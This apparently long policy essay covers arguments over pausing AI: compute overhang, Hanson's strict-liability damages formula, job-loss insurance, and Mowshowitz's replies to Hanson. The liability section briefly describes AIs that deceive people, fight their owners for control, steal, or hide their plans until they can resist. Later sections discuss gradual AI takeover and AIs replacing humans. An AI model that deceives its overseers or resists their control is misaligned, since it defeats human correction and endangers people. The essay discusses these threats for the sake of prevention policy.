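A long pause at GPT-4's level would have done more harm. GPT-4 was too weak to do much of what worries people about the 2026 models, so researchers could not have studied those failures in it. This favours the surgical pause, which would come late, when there is more to study, and Hanson's argument about learning is much weaker against it. But, as Alexander says, nobody may know when that point has come.

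Compute overhang is a separate harm. Belrose noted that most proposals would stop the training of large models but not the development of better chips, whose performance for the price was doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, chips would improve 16-fold over ten years and 256-fold over twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, companies could use the whole improvement immediately, and capabilities might jump faster than anyone could test and correct the new systems. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but Belrose pointed out that the hardware for legal training would still improve faster than without a pause.

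The size of the jump is uncertain. Belrose's figures depend on chips improving at the same rate during a pause as before it, but companies would probably spend less on AI chips if they could not use them to train bigger models. Hanson does not mention overhang in his objections, though it could support them. He thinks foom is unlikely partly because innovation usually comes in many small steps, and a pause might combine several years of steps into one.

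Alexander took most of these harms seriously but was still willing to try a pause. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But he also thought there was a more than 50% chance that, without AI, civilization would be dead or in steep decline within a hundred years, most likely because of engineered diseases. He therefore wanted any pause to be short and carefully designed. He favoured a regulatory or surgical pause, which would be strong if enough countries joined and otherwise weak enough that hostile countries could not catch up. He added that the difficulty of getting China to agree shouldn't stop the US from starting negotiations, since it could refuse to sign a bad treaty.

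### Making AI companies pay for near misses

Hanson would rather make companies pay for the harm their AI does. In *Foom Liability* he proposes a policy he hopes will seem sensible to people with very different estimates of the risk. It should do a lot of good if foom is likely and little harm if it isn't.

Liability would be strict, meaning that a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. US law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way, because courts find it hard to say how much care is enough. Companies would also have to carry insurance, to prove that they could pay. The damages D would follow a formula:

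D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with M above zero and F above one. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that helped cause the harm. Seven are things the AI did: it improved itself, acted as an agent, worked across a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owner for control of itself, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owner monitored it negligently.

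Suppose M is $10 million and F is 2. An accident that did $1 million of harm with none of the warning signs would cost the company $11 million. With four of the signs it would cost $176 million, and with all eight about $2.8 billion. The idea is that many AIs would try and fail to take over the world for every one that succeeded, so a company that works hard to avoid the failed attempts will also make a successful one less likely.

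The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed something similar. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explains that if an AI killed a million people, the company would go bankrupt and no plausible insurance policy would cover the damages. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI adds that after a large enough disaster there might be no working legal system to enforce an award. Both recommend that courts impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. Barnett was also sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to a pause.

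This only works if small disasters come before the large one. In the scenario Hanson wants to prevent, the AI hides its plans until it can resist its owners. A clumsy AI would give itself away early, and its owner would pay, but a patient one might do nothing a court could punish until it was too late. It is plausible that clumsy AIs would come first if AI improves gradually, but much less so if it does not.

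Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. But worldwide enforcement is open to part of Hanson's own objection to a pause. A country could attract AI companies by refusing to adopt the scheme, much as tax havens attract money. Courts would need less power than the enforcers of a global pause, since they would act after an accident and would not have to watch every computer, but they would still need some way to reach companies abroad.

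The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on capability growth, the kind of control Hanson opposes. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### Insuring workers against AI

For job losses, Hanson wants people to buy insurance well before they need it. The insured event could be, for example, that by a set date the share of adults in the labour force has fallen from over 35% to under 10% within ten years. A fund takes a broad mix of shares, bonds and property and splits it into two assets. Workers buy the one that pays out only if the event happens, and investors buy the one that pays out only if it doesn't. If AI takes most jobs, the workers own the whole mix and can live on it. Otherwise, the investors earn more than they would have by simply holding the mix.

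Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000-a-year job against a 1% yearly risk of loss would cost about $300 a year. But at a fair price, $300 buys a single payment of $30,000, which is one year's wages. Someone with twenty working years left would need far more, unless investments grew very fast after the job loss. Hanson expects an AI economy to double every few months, so investments might grow that fast, but workers would be depending on their own funds to share in the growth.

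Under this definition, the insurance would pay nothing if AI put a third of workers out of a job, or took most jobs over twenty-five years. Many of the people who most need it could not afford the premium, and Hanson says that regulations may prevent anyone from selling such assets to workers. He suggests that technology companies could buy them for their employees, and cities or regions for their citizens.

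## What has Mowshowitz said about pausing AI and about Hanson's arguments?

Mowshowitz has replied directly to Hanson at least three times. In May 2023 they disagreed about creating AIs that would need rights, in June 2023 about whether Hanson expects human extinction, and in January 2024 about how soon AI will transform the economy. None of these replies addresses Hanson's objections to a pause. No reply to Hanson's 2026 posts was found. No recording of a conversation between the two was found either, although Mowshowitz mentioned in June 2023 that they had talked.

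Mowshowitz had long known Hanson's arguments by then. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he says the foom debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky brought him into rationalist circles, where much of the early argument about AI risk took place.

### Creating AIs that would need rights

An article in The Atlantic raised the idea of never creating sentient AI, so that nobody would have to give it rights. Hanson objected that this would forgo a "cosmic-sized opportunity". Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #11: In Search of a Moat*, replied by comparing this to immigration. A country could gain a lot from guest workers it owed nothing, and the workers would gain too. But Mowshowitz thinks such bargains don't last, because the country comes to owe the newcomers, and especially their children, proper treatment. The country is unwilling to give them that, so it keeps them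 out.

Mowshowitz expects people to face the same choice about sentient AIs, with much more at stake. If AIs that were smarter and faster than humans, and that anyone could copy, had the same legal rights as humans, they would win economically and in elections. He concludes that granting them rights would be suicide, whether or not we had a moral duty to. In his view, anyone who doesn't want that outcome must stop people from building such systems until humanity is willing and able to keep permanent control of them.

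This argument answers only part of Hanson's claim. It describes what humans would lose from the opportunity, but someone who counts AIs as our descendants could accept every step and still want them to exist. Mowshowitz saw this and wrote that Hanson was fine with the outcome. The premise about guest workers is also too strong, since several Gulf states have kept large foreign workforces without political rights for decades. But those workers are not more capable than everyone who governs them, so the example offers little reassurance about AI.

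One clear strength of the argument against Hanson is that it does not depend on foom. Many AIs could take over gradually, through ordinary competition and voting. A commenter on the LessWrong link post of Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) similarly said that many of the scenarios people worry about involve a slow takeoff.

### Whether Hanson expects extinction

In June 2023, Mowshowitz published an essay that described Hanson as expecting human extinction. Hanson objected in the comments on Mowshowitz's blog. He expected our descendants to change a lot over the long run, but thought "extinction" gave the wrong impression. He asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are extinct because we are so different from them. Someone replied that those ancestors were *Homo erectus*, which most people do call extinct.

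Mowshowitz replied that he had understood from their discussion that Hanson expected computer programs to replace us, mostly without our values, and much sooner than in a million years. He apologized for not checking first and rewrote the passage to say that Hanson expected machines very different from us to replace biological humans, "in a way that I would consider human extinction". He added that Hanson regards the machines as our descendants and thinks the alternative would be worse.

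Hanson still objected to the new version's claim that the machines would mostly not share our values. He expected some differences, but not enough to justify "mostly". He agreed that change would probably be faster than in the past, but did not see what speed had to do with extinction.

Hanson is right that speed does not settle whether a species has gone extinct, but speed still matters. When change takes a million years, each generation lives out its life and raises the next one. If machines replace humans within a few decades, it happens to people already alive, and they may reasonably care whether they are killed, pushed aside or left in peace. The rewording made Mowshowitz's account fairer, but neither man gave the other any evidence about how much of our values the machines would keep, which is the substantive part of their disagreement.

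### The bet on AI's economic impact

Around the start of 2024, Hanson predicted that the new year, like every earlier one, would not bring the economic impact or investment prices one might expect if AI were going to take over most of the economy in a decade or so. He offered to bet on this at ten to one.

Mowshowitz complained in *AI #45: To Be Determined* (January 2024) that Hanson would not accept an exponential trend as evidence, or concede that most of the investment in AI and most of its value were still to come. Mowshowitz thought that if AI were going to take over most of the economy, the world would look much as it did then, with most people failing to notice.

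Figures in the same post show how this could be true. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 20% in two months, to $1.6 billion a year. At that rate it would reach about $90 trillion in ten years, close to the whole world's output in 2023. The calculation shows that small revenues today don't rule out enormous ones in ten years, though nobody should expect two months' growth to continue for a decade.

Mowshowitz's answer is weaker on investment prices. Share prices depend on expected future profits, so if investors had expected AI to take over the economy, AI companies should already have been worth far more. Mowshowitz has to suppose that investors were failing to notice too. The market value of the chip maker Nvidia rose from about $1.2 trillion to $3.3 trillion during 2024, which suggests investors had underestimated something. But even the higher figure is small compared with the value of most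 of the world economy, so Hanson's prediction for the year looks right.

Mowshowitz and Hanson never agreed on how to test the larger question. Mowshowitz asked for terms he could use in a prediction market, and Hanson suggested the combined market value of AI firms, which Mowshowitz did not know how to measure. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI #45* commented that Hanson had already lost a bet on whether GPT language models would bring in less than $1 billion.

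### The Dial of Progress

The June 2023 essay was mainly about Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen. Both had recently dismissed warnings about AI with arguments that Mowshowitz found bizarrely poor, and he wanted to know why such intelligent people would make them. His theory was that they think the public can't handle nuance. On this view, society has a single "Dial of Progress", and every argument about housing, energy, medicine or AI turns it up or down. A person who warns that AI might kill everyone turns the whole dial down, even if they meant AI to be a narrow exception. For someone who believes this and thinks too much restriction is already ruining the country, it makes sense to cheer for progress everywhere and not worry much about whether each argument is sound.

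Mowshowitz thought this was partly true of how politics works but disliked the conclusion. He asked people to stop using bad arguments for good causes, because only careful and detailed solutions were likely to prevent an AI disaster.

Despite his strong worry about extinction, if a single dial controlled progress in both AI and everything else, Mowshowitz would turn it up as far as it would go within any practical range, even though this might get everyone killed sooner. He thought that people in a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI and feel less pressure to gamble on it. He would prefer two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else.

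Mowshowitz used Covid as an example, and Hanson had taken part in that debate. In March 2020, Hanson wanted to let small groups choose to be infected if they stayed isolated. Cowen told him that in practice this would amount to letting the disease spread, because governments could send the public only very blunt messages. Hanson asked him to justify such a strong claim. Hanson was defending a careful exception against someone who thought the public would ignore its limits, and Mowshowitz was in a similar position with AI three years later.

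The essay put Hanson at the extreme pro-progress end, but the theory, which is about people who simplify what they say for effect, doesn't explain him well. Hanson says openly that AIs may replace us and that he can accept this, which someone trying to make progress popular would be unlikely to say. By 2026 he also thought the world was changing too much in some ways.

One commenter pointed out that most people already think governments should regulate superweapons and don't count them as progress. If so, people judge some technologies separately from progress in general, but it is unclear whether they will come to see advanced AI as they see weapons. Another reader replied that people treat technologies with peaceful uses differently, and AI has such uses. Mowshowitz admitted that Covid rules, such as those on masks and meeting outdoors, had become somewhat more sensible over time because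 some people kept pressing for the details. A pause confined to frontier models would need the same kind of effort.

### Why he treats AI as an exception

Mowshowitz dislikes most regulation. He titled one section of *AI #11* "Can We Please Stop Strangling Everything Except AI?" Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that he could think of no fix for America's debt except growth driven by technology. Mowshowitz thought much of the enthusiasm for fast AI development came from this kind of despair. He argued that governments could get a lot of growth without more dangerous AI if they dropped pointless rules, starting with the ones that stop people building homes where others want to live.

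He makes an exception mainly because people may permanently lose control to systems more capable than themselves. With most products, a free market can try many versions and drop the bad ones. But if anyone could download and modify a dangerous AI, somebody would eventually do the worst possible thing with it, so he strongly opposed publishing the most powerful models. He wrote that many well-meaning people with good instincts about open competition were "not understanding that this time is different". Hanson rejects this kind of claim in his 2026 title, *This Time Is Always Different*, though nothing suggests he was thinking of Mowshowitz.

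In the same post, Mowshowitz responded to an argument close to Hanson's case for waiting. Microsoft's chief economist had said that governments should not regulate AI until they saw meaningful harm, just as they had first required driving licences after dozens of people died in car accidents. Mowshowitz thought this attitude would lead to bad outcomes, because car accidents leave most people alive to write laws afterwards and an AI disaster might not.

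A commenter asked how anyone would know when to cut off open development, and how the resulting control could avoid becoming a "totalitarian nightmare". Hanson shares the second worry. Mowshowitz identifies large training runs and the few leading labs as the things to control in *AI #11*, but does not say what powers a government would need.

### His position on a pause

Mowshowitz criticised the March 2023 letter but never treated it as a major mistake. *AI #45* shares a list of the most important AI governance events of 2023, with the letter among the honourable mentions. He wanted to move the fight over OpenAI's board into the top five but did not suggest moving the letter.

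Mowshowitz thought much stronger measures would eventually be necessary. In May 2023 he agreed with the view that any "clearly feasible" policy would, on its own, probably fail to prevent human extinction. He still wanted people to pursue whatever modest policies they could get, while saying plainly what else would be needed. By that standard, a six-month pause could be a useful start but could not solve the problem.

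He was also impatient with people who thought a pause was impossible and therefore not worth attempting. When the columnist Megan McArdle argued that a race to advanced AI was inevitable and that people might as well be hopeful, he replied that with that attitude it would be inevitable. He thought it was still possible to get a few labs, or two countries with five labs between them, to cooperate.

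A month later, Mowshowitz suggested several trades to people like Cowen and Andreessen. In one, those worried about AI would campaign less for a slowdown and more for safety work on the same scale as capabilities work. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had proposed matching spending on the two roughly dollar for dollar. Mowshowitz said this went far beyond what even Anthropic was doing, but he did not think it absurd. The offer suggests that he saw a pause as one way to avoid extinction, which he might give up for a better one.

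### How large he thinks the risk is

At the start of 2024, Mowshowitz said his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, had fallen over the previous year. Governments, AI labs and the public had reacted more sensibly than he expected, though he thought things had worsened after the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. AI had also improved more slowly since GPT-4's release than he had expected at the time.

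Mowshowitz's expectation of doom does not depend on every part of the standard argument for it. In *AI #11* he discusses a version by Rob Bensinger, which includes the premise that early AI systems able to do advanced science will soon be capable of killing everyone. Mowshowitz said he and most others questioned this premise most, but he still expected ruin if it was false, because he saw so many other obstacles. This makes his view harder for Hanson to change, since showing that AI will improve gradually would rule out only some of the dangers he sees.

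By spring 2025 his estimate seems to have been rising again. The title of *Is o3 AGI?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with him from around the release of OpenAI's o3 model, includes "Rising p(doom)" as a topic. Later that year he returned for *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The title suggests that he expected advanced AI to take longer but still worried about how companies were training it. The latest of these statements is from 2025, and none shows what he thinks of the bills now before Congress.

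Such estimates may not measure the same thing as Hanson's figure of less than 1%. Mowshowitz's *The Crux List*, a collection of questions that could change a person's estimate, distinguishes between the chance of a catastrophe caused by loss of control and the chance of one if somebody builds human-level AI. Somebody who thinks such AI is a century away could put the first chance low for the near future and the second high. Hanson and Mowshowitz also disagree about what counts as doom.

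### What they share and where they part

Both men want faster economic growth and think governments block too many useful things. Both also expect AIs to end up running the future unless people make a great and lasting effort to prevent it. Hanson is alarmed by the powers this effort would require. Mowshowitz thinks people must find a way to keep control anyway, despite economic incentives to loosen it and moral arguments for giving AIs rights.

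Hanson and Mowshowitz differ most about whether AIs that replaced us would be acceptable successors. Evidence about what AIs value might reduce that disagreement, but no evidence about their capabilities can settle it. They also disagree about how far we can rely on the past to predict the future. Mowshowitz thinks that making something much smarter than humans is already the kind of concrete reason Hanson asks for, and he criticized Cowen for assuming despite this that the future would look like the past.

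Hanson and Mowshowitz both distrust regulators but favor different policies. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #45* that most of the work banks do against money laundering is "fake" and costs thousands of dollars for every dollar it catches. In May 2023 he expected little from the White House's first steps on AI and wished the people involved knew what they were doing. He still wants governments to control the most dangerous AI, because he thinks the alternative is probably extinction.

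Mowshowitz may also be less pessimistic than Hanson about whether officials ever lift restrictions. In the comments on *AI #11*, a reader told him that people will never loosen regulation because the argument for a rule always sounds more convincing than the argument for dropping it. A reply, apparently from Mowshowitz, called this defeatism and said that campaigners for more housing were winning some of their battles. That is some evidence that voters can undo bad rules, but they have had decades to see the harm from housing restrictions, while during a pause they would have to judge the benefits of an AI that nobody had built.
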